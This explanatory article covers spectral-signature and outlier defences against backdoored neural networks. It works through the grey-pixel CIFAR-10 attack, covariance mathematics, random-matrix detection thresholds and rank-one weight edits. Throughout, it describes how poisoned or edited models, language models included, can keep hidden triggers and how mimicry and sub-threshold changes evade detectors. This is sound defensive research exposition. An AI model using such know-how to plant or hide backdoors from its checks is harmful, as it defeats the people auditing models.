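# Outlier detection and spectral signatures for finding poisoned neural networks, and why mimicry defeats them

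## What do these detectors inspect, and what are they looking for?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network does its ordinary job about as well as any other. Researchers have planted backdoors, which some of them call "trojans", in image classifiers, language models, malware filters and game-playing agents. Outlier detection is a family of defences based on the idea that installing a backdoor disturbs the numbers inside a network, so a defender who measures those numbers may find some that are far from the rest.

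Nearly all the evidence about such tests comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, states that hidden triggers have not yet been found in the wild. The programme's detectors found no coordinated attack among models from public repositories, though they may have missed one.

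### One grey pixel

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one of its backdoors, the attacker takes pictures of planes and adds a single grey pixel near the bottom right of each, where it could pass for a bit of cloud. The attacker then labels these pictures "bird" and adds them to the training set. Each altered picture is a poisoned example. The user, unaware of the altered pictures, trains a classifier on the whole set.

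Suppose the attacker adds 500 such pictures, a tenth of the size of the bird class and about 1% of the full training set. In the row of results that appears to belong to this backdoor, the trained network labels 92.32% of ordinary test images correctly. Given planes with the grey pixel, it answers "bird" 89.80% of the time. A network trained on clean data makes that mistake on 1.20% of the same pictures. With only 250 poisoned pictures the figure drops to 74.20%. (Tran and colleagues write in their introduction that 250 can push the rate above 90%. That holds for several of their other backdoors, but they say themselves, further on, that it is too few for this one.)

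The clean network classifies 92.67% of the 10,000 ordinary test images correctly. The backdoored network gets 35 fewer right, a difference nobody would notice. Another backdoored network in the same experiments scored 92.87%, higher than the clean one.

An accuracy test misses the backdoor because none of the test images contains the trigger pixel. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoors in image classifiers, the user accepts a network from an outside trainer if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target, and the attacker makes sure the backdoored network meets that target. Gu and colleagues built 90 single-pixel backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, one for every way of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell.

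Testing for the trigger directly is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A single coloured pixel in a CIFAR-10 image can have about 17 billion combinations of position and colour. Many of those would act alike, but the trigger could also be a patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, a slight warp or a pair of glasses. One family of defences does search for the trigger, by working backwards from the network's outputs. Outlier tests instead look for traces the trigger left behind.

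### Examples, weights and updates

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The outputs are the layer's activations. An input's representation at a chosen layer is the vector of activations it produces there. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

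The trigger should leave a trace in these numbers, because one pixel can outweigh an entire plane only if the network amplifies it somewhere. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in a traffic-sign detector that they had backdoored with stickers. Three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

A defender who holds the training data can look for signs of poisoning in the network's internal representations. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example back through it, and compares the representations of examples that share a label. Pictures of birds should have similar representations, while planes marked with a grey pixel and labelled "bird" may not fit with them. The defender can then delete individual flagged examples and train again. This requires the dataset and the ability to train on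 it, and some methods also require a small trusted set of clean examples. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, treats such a set as a standard assumption, but a defender who doubts the whole dataset may not have one.

Many organisations download or buy a finished model and never see its training data, so all they have is a file of weights. Reese and colleagues aimed their programme at this situation, and nearly 60% of the defences in the review by Abad and colleagues are also applied after training. A weight test needs no inputs. It computes summary numbers from the weight matrices, such as averages, norms and the singular values explained below, and flags the model as a whole.

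The defender needs something to compare those numbers with. If the defender has reference models, some clean and some poisoned, they can train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public model, the defender can subtract the public model's weights and inspect the difference. Subtraction makes sense only when the two models share a starting point, because networks trained from scratch begin with different random weights and end up with very different ones, even when they do the same job equally well.

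The remaining object that detectors inspect is the update. In federated learning, many participants train one model together without handing over their data. *PerDoor* (2022), a study of backdoors in this setting, describes a round in which a central server sends the current model to a few participants. Each participant trains it on private data and returns the difference between the new weights and the old, and the server averages these differences into the shared model. A defender running the server can compare the updates within a round, flag any participant's update that stands apart, and discard it or give it less weight. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) points out that privacy protections can keep the server from seeing individual updates, which leaves the defender nothing to compare.

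### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter a dataset at will before releasing it but doesn't know the architecture or loss function the victim will use. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the training algorithm but has no more control, because the user still does the training. Such an attacker can influence the weights only through the training examples. These examples don't need false labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists clean-label attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the internal representations of the poisoned inputs but keeps their labels plausible, so a person checking labels against pictures would find nothing wrong.

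An attacker who runs the training has far more options. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a victim who has a clean dataset and a chosen architecture but lacks the computing power to train the model, and so hires a third party. The third party adds the poison during training and returns the finished model. Inspecting the victim's dataset would find nothing, because the poison never entered that copy. Gu and colleagues allow the hostile trainer to change the learning rate, the batch size or any other part of the procedure. Controlling the procedure also gives the attacker more ways to use mimicry, which means matching poisoned data, activations or weights to the ordinary statistics that a detector checks.

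An attacker who controls the final weights can insert a backdoor without ordinary training. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, an attack that adds a backdoor to a language model by editing selected weights, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. A more familiar method is to download a public model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result under a similar name. A hostile participant in federated learning likewise controls the update it submits, and *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* showed that one participant could use this control to replace the joint model.

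These categories leave some attacks out. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, lists control of the source code as a separate capability. A backdoor can also be built into a network's architecture, though Reese and colleagues exclude such backdoors because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published one. The categories also don't cover what an attacker knows about the defence, which is separate from what the attacker controls. An adaptive attacker knows which test is coming and designs the attack around it. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of proposed defences consider such an attacker.

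### A worked example in two dimensions

The same arithmetic applies to representations, weight matrices and updates, and two dimensions are enough to show it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a layer has just two neurons, so it represents each image as a pair of numbers. Ten training images are labelled "bird". Eight are clean and two are planes with the grey pixel, but the defender does not know which.

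| Image | Representation | After subtracting the mean | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 2) | (−1, −3) | 8 |
| Clean | (2, 4) | (−3, −1) | 8 |
| Clean | (6, 2) | (1, −3) | 2 |
| Clean | (2, 6) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| Clean | (5, 3) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Clean | (3, 5) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean | (7, 3) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Clean | (3, 7) | (−2, 2) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (10, 8) | (5, 3) | 32 |
| Poisoned | (8, 10) | (3, 5) | 32 |

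The mean of the ten representations is (5, 5). Subtracting it from each representation, which is called centring, gives the third column. The variance of a neuron is the average of its squared centred coordinates over all the images, which is 6.6 for both neurons. The covariance between the neurons is the average product of each image's two centred coordinates. It is 2.2, which is positive because the neurons tend to rise together. The covariance matrix contains these numbers, with 6.6 and 2.2 in its first row and 2.2 and 6.6 in its second.

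The matrix C gives the variance of the images in any direction, including diagonals. For a direction v of length one, the variance is vᵀCv. It is largest along the rising diagonal, where both neurons increase equally, at (6.6 + 6.6 + 2 × 2.2)/2 = 8.8. It is smallest along the falling diagonal, where one neuron increases as much as the other decreases, at 4.4.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, too many to find the extreme directions by trial and error, so detectors use singular value decomposition. It factors the matrix M, whose rows are the centred vectors, as M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them, and Σ holds a singular value for each. The variance in a direction is its singular value squared, divided by the number of rows. The two singular values in the example are about 9.4 and 6.6, the square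 roots of 88 and 44. The direction with the larger one, the rising diagonal, is the top singular direction.

The eight clean images alone have variance 1 along the rising diagonal and 5 along the falling diagonal, so their top direction is the falling diagonal. Adding the two poisoned images raises the variance along the rising diagonal from 1 to 8.8, which turns the top direction by ninety degrees.

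The outlier score is the square of each image's distance from the mean along the top direction. The first poisoned image's centred coordinates add up to 8, so its position along the diagonal is 8/√2 and its score is 32. Because the distance is squared, images on either side of the mean can score highly. Two of the clean images score 8, partly because the poisoned pair shifted the mean away from them. Tran and colleagues built their spectral signature method on this score.

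The defender must pick a threshold to turn scores into decisions. With a threshold of 20, the test flags both poisoned images and nothing else. But the calculation doesn't check for a backdoor, so two unusual but clean photographs with the same representations would also have scored 32. Reese and colleagues had a related problem when inspecting whole models. False positives were a major issue throughout their programme, often because a detector had picked up a network's ordinary errors.

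### Measuring a detector and an attack

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. In the example, a threshold of 20 gives a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. If the threshold is lowered to 5, the test also flags the two clean images that scored 8, so the false positive rate rises to two in eight, or 25%, while the true positive rate stays at 100%.

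Both rates depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random poisoned item scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has two poisoned and eight clean images, which makes 16 poisoned-clean pairs. The poisoned image scores higher in all of them, so the AUC is 1. If one poisoned image had scored 5 instead of 32, it would have scored below the two clean images at 8, and the AUC would have been 14/16, or 0.875.

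Reese and colleagues' programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers very heavily, and teams spent a good deal of effort adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid the penalty. The programme then switched to the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Its weakness is that it includes thresholds no defender would use, so two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates.

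The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor does what the attacker wanted, which was 89.80% for the grey pixel. It describes the backdoor rather than the detector, and a good detection rate doesn't determine what it will be after filtering. If a filter catches 90% of the 500 poisoned planes, 50 remain in the training set, and the defender has to retrain and measure to learn whether 50 are enough for the backdoor to work. The rate can also stay above zero when no poison remains. For another backdoor that Tran and colleagues tested, with "cat" as its target, a network trained on clean data classified 8% of the triggered images as cats.

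Papers on defences do not consistently report attack success rate and accuracy on clean inputs. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and about 80% at security conferences reported the attack success rate. Only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported accuracy on clean inputs, which readers need to judge whether a defence damaged the network's normal performance.

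## How does a spectral signature expose poisoned training examples?

Tran and colleagues presented their method at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018, when they knew of no effective defence against backdoors. They reported that every backdoor attack known at the time left the same trace, which they named a spectral signature. Poisoned examples produce this signature, which is an unusually strong direction in the covariance of the representations. Some later attacks don't leave it, but researchers still use the test. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning.

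### From a suspect dataset to a retrained network

The defender starts with a labelled training set and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples in it, say 500 for the grey-pixel attack. The defender then trains a network on the whole set. This network will have the backdoor, which the method requires because the trace appears only once a network has learned to respond to the trigger.

The defender then takes one label at a time. For "bird", they run all 5,500 pictures with that label through the network and record each picture's representation R(xᵢ) at a chosen late layer. They centre these vectors and score them as in the two-dimensional example. With R̄ for the mean representation and v for the top singular direction, the outlier score of a picture is

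τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Next the defender deletes the 750 pictures with the highest scores, which is 1.5 times the bound. The extra 250 leave room for clean pictures that score higher than some of the poisoned ones. Since the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, the published algorithm repeats the deletion for every label. With ten labels, it removes 7,500 of the 50,500 pictures, and at least 7,000 of those are clean. Finally the defender throws away the backdoored network and trains a new one from random weights on the remaining pictures.

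### What the poison adds to the covariance

The representations under one label are a mixture of two populations. A fraction 1 − ε comes from clean pictures, with mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and the remaining ε comes from poisoned pictures, with mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. The difference between the means is Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The mixture mean lies on the line between the two means, close to the clean one. The clean mean is offset from the mixture mean by εΔ, and the poisoned mean is offset from it by −(1 − ε)Δ.

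Each population contributes its own covariance, plus a term for the offset of its mean. The clean pictures contribute (1 − ε)(Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ) and the poisoned ones ε(Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ). Adding these gives the covariance of the mixture:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term, the spectral signature, adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line joining the two means and none perpendicular to it.

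The formula gives the correct variance for the ten images in the two-dimensional example. The eight clean images have mean (4, 4) and the two poisoned ones have mean (9, 9), so ‖Δ‖² is 50. With ε = 0.2, the last term adds 0.16 × 50 = 8 along the rising diagonal. The clean images add 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the poisoned pair adds nothing because both images have the same position on that diagonal. The total is 8.8, the variance found before.

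The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive corrupted data. Li, one of the paper's three authors, now teaches it in the University of Washington's graduate course *Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2025). Outliers that make up a share ε of the data can move the mean a distance s only if their own mean is s/ε from the clean mean, which adds at least (1 − ε)s²/ε to the variance. With ε at 5%, moving the mean by one unit adds 19 units of variance. *Lecture 4* (2025) of the course proves a bound of this kind for outliers placed anywhere. So if the largest variance in any direction is small, outliers cannot have moved the mean far. This guarantee covers only the mean and doesn't protect against poison that leaves the mean unchanged.

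### How far apart must the means lie?

For the deletion step to work, the top direction has to separate the two populations. Tran and colleagues call them ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t exists such that, along v, less than a share ε of the clean examples lie farther than t from the mixture mean, and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie nearer than t. Their lemma gives a sufficient condition. If ε is below one half, and neither population has a variance above σ² in any direction, then the two are separable whenever

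‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At ε = 5%, the means must be √120 ≈ 11σ apart, and at 1% they must be √600 ≈ 24.5σ apart. The required distance doubles each time the poisoned fraction falls to a quarter of its previous value.

The proof first shows that v points mostly along Δ. In the direction of Δ itself, the mixture has a variance of at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and v, as the direction of greatest variance, must have at least as much. The two populations' own spread can supply no more than σ² of it. The rest has to come from the gap between the means as it appears along v, written ⟨v, Δ⟩:

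ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − σ²

If ε = 5% and distances are measured in units of σ, then ‖Δ‖² is 120, and the inequality gives ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ 120 − 21.05 = 98.95. The means are therefore at least 9.95 apart along v, compared with 10.95 in the full space.

The second half of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean, or 5% for k = 4.47. The clean mean lies 0.50 from the mixture mean, so at most 5% of clean examples lie beyond a threshold of 0.50 + 4.47 = 4.97. The poisoned mean lies 9.45 from the mixture mean on the other side, which is 4.48 past the threshold, so at most 5% of poisoned examples fall short of it. The margin is tiny, and for larger ε the means must be slightly further apart than the lemma states for this argument to work. This hardly matters, because Tran and colleagues describe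 their constants as somewhat arbitrary.

Separability also does not guarantee that the test removes all the poison. In a class of 5,000 pictures with 250 poisoned, the definition allows up to 237 clean pictures beyond the threshold. If all of these outscored the poisoned pictures, deleting the top 375 would remove only 138 poisoned ones. Conversely, the test can work perfectly even when the lemma's condition is not met. In the two-dimensional example, σ² is 5, so the lemma requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 150. It is only 50, yet both poisoned images scored far above the rest.

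### What a defender has to assume

The bound on the covariance is stricter than it looks, because the direction in which clean pictures vary most sets σ, even if it has nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose the representations of birds vary enormously between close-ups and distant flocks. Poisoned planes could stand well clear of the birds in some quieter direction, and the top singular direction would still be the one that separates close-ups from flocks. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found this happening with a single-pixel backdoor, where the 2018 method failed between about 64 and 256 poisoned examples although the attack still had some effect. (Sampling noise is a further obstacle. The version of the lemma for finite datasets replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires more examples as the representation gets longer.)

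The second assumption, that the means differ, requires the poisoned examples to have something in common. A shared trigger can push all their representations in the same direction, which moves their mean. If each were pushed in a different direction, the pushes would largely cancel. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested the method on poisoned code that had no explicit trigger. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.34 out of 1. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) treats this separation as an assumption that an informed attacker can violate.

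The defender also has to guess ε. Guessing too low leaves poison in the training set, and guessing too high throws away clean data. The true poisoned share of the target class must also stay below one half, and a small share of the whole dataset can exceed that limit if the attacker concentrates the poison in one class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested the spectral score on CIFAR-10 with poison equal to 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole dataset, or 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. The AUC was 0.934, 0.811 and 0.545, respectively.

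More poison can be harder to find, even when it strengthens the signature. For a given Δ, the signature is strongest when ε is one half, because that maximizes the factor ε(1 − ε). But the mixture mean then lies exactly midway between the clean and poisoned populations, so squared distance from that mean can't tell them apart.

### The results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They chose four pairs of source and target labels by hand and four at random. For each pair, they generated backdoors shaped like a single pixel, an X or an L, with random positions and colours. They also used two hand-made backdoors, including the grey pixel. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures and measured the attack success rate on 1,000 triggered test images. They took the representations from the second-to-last block of layers because the method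 removed the most poison there on average.

The table gives eight of the sixteen runs in the main results. The first two rows appear to be for the grey pixel. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data gives the attacker's answer.

| Target label | Poisoned pictures added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned pictures left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
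|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

No poisoned examples remained in nine of the sixteen runs, and in all sixteen the attack success rate after retraining was within a percentage point of the clean network's. A longer list in the appendix includes one run that ended 1.5 points above the clean network. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.67% for the clean network, so deleting thousands of clean pictures did little harm to accuracy in these runs.

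With 500 grey-pixel planes, the 750 pictures deleted from the bird class must have been 493 planes and 257 birds, a true positive rate of 98.6% and a false positive rate of about 5%. With 250 planes, the filter caught only 193, or 77%, but the remaining 57 were too few to keep the backdoor working. The runs that left the most poison were also those where the backdoor had worked least well before filtering. This fits the idea that the test measures how strongly the network responds to the trigger, so a trigger the network has only partly learned produces a weaker signature. It also means that some of the poison the filter missed was the least dangerous.

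For two of the backdoors, the paper also gives the top three singular values of the centred representations, with and without the poisoned pictures:

| Pictures | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1194 | 1116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1613 | 1207 | 1130 |
| Cats | 1017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1884 | 1031 | 914 |

The second value with poison is close to the first value without it, and the third with poison is close to the second without it. The poison seems to have added a new top direction and moved the others down one place.

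These numbers agree with the covariance formula. Adding the planes shifted the mean of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 planes, as in the accompanying plots, they made up one eleventh of the class, so their mean was 11 × 6.19 ≈ 68 away from the birds' mean. That gap alone would produce a singular value of about 1,453, and ordinary variation along the same direction can account for the rest of the 1,613.

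The lemma's condition did not hold in these experiments. The top singular value of the clean birds, 1194, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17, so the two means were only about 4σ apart. The lemma requires 8.1σ when one eleventh of the examples are poisoned. The cars were about 5.6σ from the cats, which is also too close. The method still removed nearly all the poison, so the lemma is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a guarantee of these results.

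Natural subgroups within a class could confuse the test, so Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. One conference reviewer was still not satisfied after reading their reply, because they had not tried benign outliers or strongly separated subgroups. The reviewer also objected that they had not considered how an attacker might try to evade the defence and had used only one dataset.

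### Why simpler measurements miss the poison

The paper also compares the spectral score with easier alternatives, such as running the same calculation on the raw pixels. This failed because photographs of birds differ so much from each other that one altered pixel barely affects the result. It failed even when the researchers turned off data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts training pictures and would have moved the pixel.

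The lengths (norms) of the representation vectors separated the two groups a little but left a large overlap. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, explains why length is a poor guide when vectors have many coordinates. Points from a simple bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions typically lie about √d from their mean, so even ordinary points are far from it.

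When points have 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, their typical distance from the mean is 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If some points shift by 10 units in one fixed direction, their typical distance from the old mean rises to √(4,096 + 100) ≈ 64.8. That increase is only about one standard deviation, so the distances of the two groups would overlap heavily. Along the direction of the shift, however, the shifted points are about 10 standard deviations from the old mean.

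A random direction does even worse and would typically pick up only 10/64 ≈ 0.16 of a standard deviation. In the paper's plots, the clean and poisoned pictures overlapped when projected on a random vector. The defender can use the top singular direction to know where to look, without any example of the trigger.

### Why training amplifies the trigger

The last layer computes a score for "bird" as a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. If the usual features of a plane are still present in a poisoned picture and lower that score, the trigger, a grey pixel, must change the representation enough to outweigh them. This change will be similar for all the poisoned pictures and absent from the real birds. Δ measures this shared displacement.

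The way networks learn makes such a displacement more likely. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the error on a batch of examples. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the gradients from poisoned examples add up because the trigger is always the same, while those from varied clean features partly cancel. *BackdoorBench* (2024) measured larger and more concentrated gradients for poisoned examples than for clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and found that, in the first few passes through the data, the training error fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. However, *BackdoorBench* found exceptions among simple patch triggers, where the network learned the poison more slowly than the clean data but still ended up with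 a working backdoor.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out the effect exactly for a single neuron whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a squared term, (β/2)(u · x)². One version drops the squared term, leaving a linear classifier with fixed features. The other aligns the direction u with the trigger, as a stand-in for a network that has learned its own features. In this second version, training sets β to zero on clean data but makes it non-zero when poison is added, so the poison itself creates a trigger detector.

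The detector's effect on the output grows as πα⁴, compared with πα² in the linear model, where π is the poisoned share of the source class and α is the strength of the trigger. If an attacker cuts the poison to a hundredth, the trigger must be 10 times stronger to have the same effect in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger with the learned feature. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. Pointing u straight at the trigger is an idealisation, but when Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

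There are good reasons to expect a backdoored network to respond strongly to its trigger at some layer, but they don't establish which layer will show the response or whether poisoned and clean examples will remain apart there. The two groups have to come together at the output, since the network classifies both as "bird". Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked for detection in their experiments, and they regarded the signature as a barrier for attackers. They based this on an intuition about what training rewards, and left open the possibility of an attack for which training would never produce a signature.

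## How large must a disturbance be before the spectrum shows it?

The covariance formula gives the variance that poison adds, but a defender can only estimate variances from a finite set of examples. In any such set, some direction varies more than the others by chance, and a singular value decomposition lists that direction first. The defender therefore needs to know how large the top singular value would be without poison. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues and singular values of matrices of random numbers, gives this value for pure noise.

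### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose 5,000 clean examples have representations with 512 independent coordinates, each with variance σ². The true variance is then σ² in every direction, and the variance measured along a direction the defender chose in advance will usually be within 4% of that. But the decomposition searches the whole 512-dimensional space for the direction with the largest measured variance, which will be much larger than σ².

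The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how widely the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread. These eigenvalues are the variances along the singular directions, and together they form the matrix's spectrum. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. If γ is at most 1, the eigenvalues of a large sample range from σ²(1 − √γ)² to σ²(1 + √γ)². Here γ is 0.1024 and √γ is 0.32, so they range from 0.46σ² to 1.74σ², and the top direction seems to have 74% more variance than it really has. With 50,000 examples, the upper edge would drop to 1.21σ².

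### When a direction leaves the noise

Now suppose one direction really does have extra variance, (1 + θ)σ² instead of σ². It would be natural to expect the top eigenvalue to rise a little for any positive θ. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp transition instead. In a large sample, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise until θ exceeds √γ. Beyond that point it separates and settles at

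σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ)

Their proof was for complex Gaussian data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, extended the result to many other kinds of noise and worked out what happens to the direction as well. If φ is the angle between the observed top direction and the true one, then above the transition

cos²φ = (θ² − γ)/(θ² + γθ)

Below the transition, the cosine between the observed and true directions is zero, so the defender learns nothing about the true direction from the observed one. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), if the true direction is equally likely to be any direction, no test can reliably distinguish extra variance this weak from no extra variance. A defender can overcome this limit only by knowing something about the direction beforehand.

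### Fifty poisoned examples among 5,000

Suppose 1% of the 5,000 examples are poisoned and both populations have variance σ² in every direction. The difference between their means, Δ, adds a relative variance of θ = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ², or 0.0099‖Δ‖²/σ². The poison becomes visible in the spectrum when θ reaches 0.32, which happens at ‖Δ‖ ≈ 5.7σ. This is well below the 24.5σ at which the separability lemma guarantees that individual examples can be told apart.

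The table shows what the formulas predict at various distances. The last column assumes that both populations are bell-shaped and that the defender deletes the 75 examples with the highest outlier scores, 1.5 times the number poisoned.

| Distance between means | θ | Largest variance observed | Cosine with true direction | Poisoned examples deleted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 0.25 | 1.74σ² | 0 | about 1 |
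| 6σ | 0.36 | 1.75σ² | 0.39 | about 20 |
| 7σ | 0.49 | 1.80σ² | 0.68 | about 49 |
| 10σ | 0.99 | 2.20σ² | 0.90 | 50 |
| 24.5σ | 5.94 | 7.06σ² | 0.99 | 50 |

At 5σ the filter does no better than deleting examples at random. At 6σ it catches 20 of the 50, although the top eigenvalue is only 0.2% above the noise edge. That eigenvalue varies by about half a percent between samples of this size, so the defender couldn't be sure anything was wrong.

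At 7σ the filter already catches nearly everything, so the lemma's requirement of 24.5σ seems very conservative. Much of the difference comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which needs a threshold ten standard deviations from the mean to ensure that at most 1% of a population lies outside it, while a bell curve needs only 2.6. Real representations may have more extreme examples than a bell curve, so 7σ might not be enough for them.

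Detecting that a dataset contains poison is still easier than identifying the poisoned examples, and the gap widens as the dataset grows. The top eigenvalue combines evidence from all the poisoned examples, while an outlier score is computed for each example separately. With 500,000 examples, still 1% poisoned, the poison becomes visible in the spectrum once the means are 1.8σ apart. At 3σ, the top eigenvalue would be 1.10σ² against a noise edge of 1.07σ², an unmistakable difference in so large a sample. The same deletion rule would catch only about 56% of the poison, because two bell curves 3σ apart overlap and more data does not reduce the overlap.

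### A change to a weight matrix

The theory also covers a weight matrix that an attacker has modified. Take a 4096 by 4096 matrix of independent random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its largest singular value will be about 1.28. Now add a rank-one change, a column of numbers multiplied by a row. It has a single non-zero singular value, which measures its strength, and it responds to only one direction of input. (A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, the small pair of matrices that many people train instead of the full weights, adds up a few such changes.)

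The top singular value stays at 1.28 unless the change has a strength above 0.64. A change of strength 0.64c, with c greater than 1, moves the top value to 0.64(c + 1/c). A change of strength 1.28 (c = 2) would therefore raise the top singular value to 1.6, and the squared cosine between the observed and true directions would be 0.75.

The hidden change can be tiny compared with the whole matrix. The squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) is 0.41 for a change of strength 0.64 and about 1,678 for the noise, a ratio of 1 to 4,096. If the change is spread evenly, it alters each weight by 0.00016, which is 1/64 of a weight's typical size.

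A rank-one change that is invisible in the spectrum can still have a large effect on a particular input. An input vector of length 1 normally produces an output of length about 0.64 from this matrix. If the input points exactly along the direction that the change responds to, the change adds another 0.64, as much as all the other weights together. For most other inputs it adds almost nothing. A real trigger may not align so closely with one direction, so its effect may be smaller.

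Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, calculated a limit on how well any test can detect such a change when its direction is random. For very large matrices, their formula implies that a test with a 5% false positive rate can detect a change of half the threshold strength at most 14% of the time.

They also simulated 128 by 128 matrices, where the threshold is a strength of about 11.3 if the noise has standard deviation 1. The transition was gradual at this size. A test with a measured false positive rate of 5% caught 31% of changes of strength 12 and practically all of those of strength 18. When they used the theoretical noise edge as the cutoff, 12.9% of the pure-noise matrices exceeded it. A cutoff two units higher produced essentially no false positives, but it missed every change of strength 12 and 28% of those of strength 18.

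*Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of private learning, also reports that a cautious test misses weaker disturbances. With 0.191 dimensions per example, the theoretical threshold for θ is 0.44, but a test that required a clear margin above the noise flagged the extra direction only when θ reached about 0.96.

### Can a backdoor work below the threshold?

These thresholds would protect a defender if a backdoor had to cross them to work. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse a model simple enough to check this. They generate random vectors with variance 1 in every direction and label half of them +1 and half −1, regardless of content. They then add a fixed trigger to some of the vectors labelled −1, change those labels to +1, and fit a linear regression. The trigger moves every poisoned vector by the same amount in the same direction, so the poison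 is a rank-one change to the data matrix.

Without a penalty on large weights, the regression's average response to the trigger is proportional to θ/(1 + θ), where θ is the poisoned share multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength. This is nearly the same θ that determines whether the poison is visible in the spectrum, since the factor 1 − ε is close to 1. But the response has no threshold above zero, and it has already reached 24% of its maximum at θ = 0.32, where the poison in the activation example first becomes visible.

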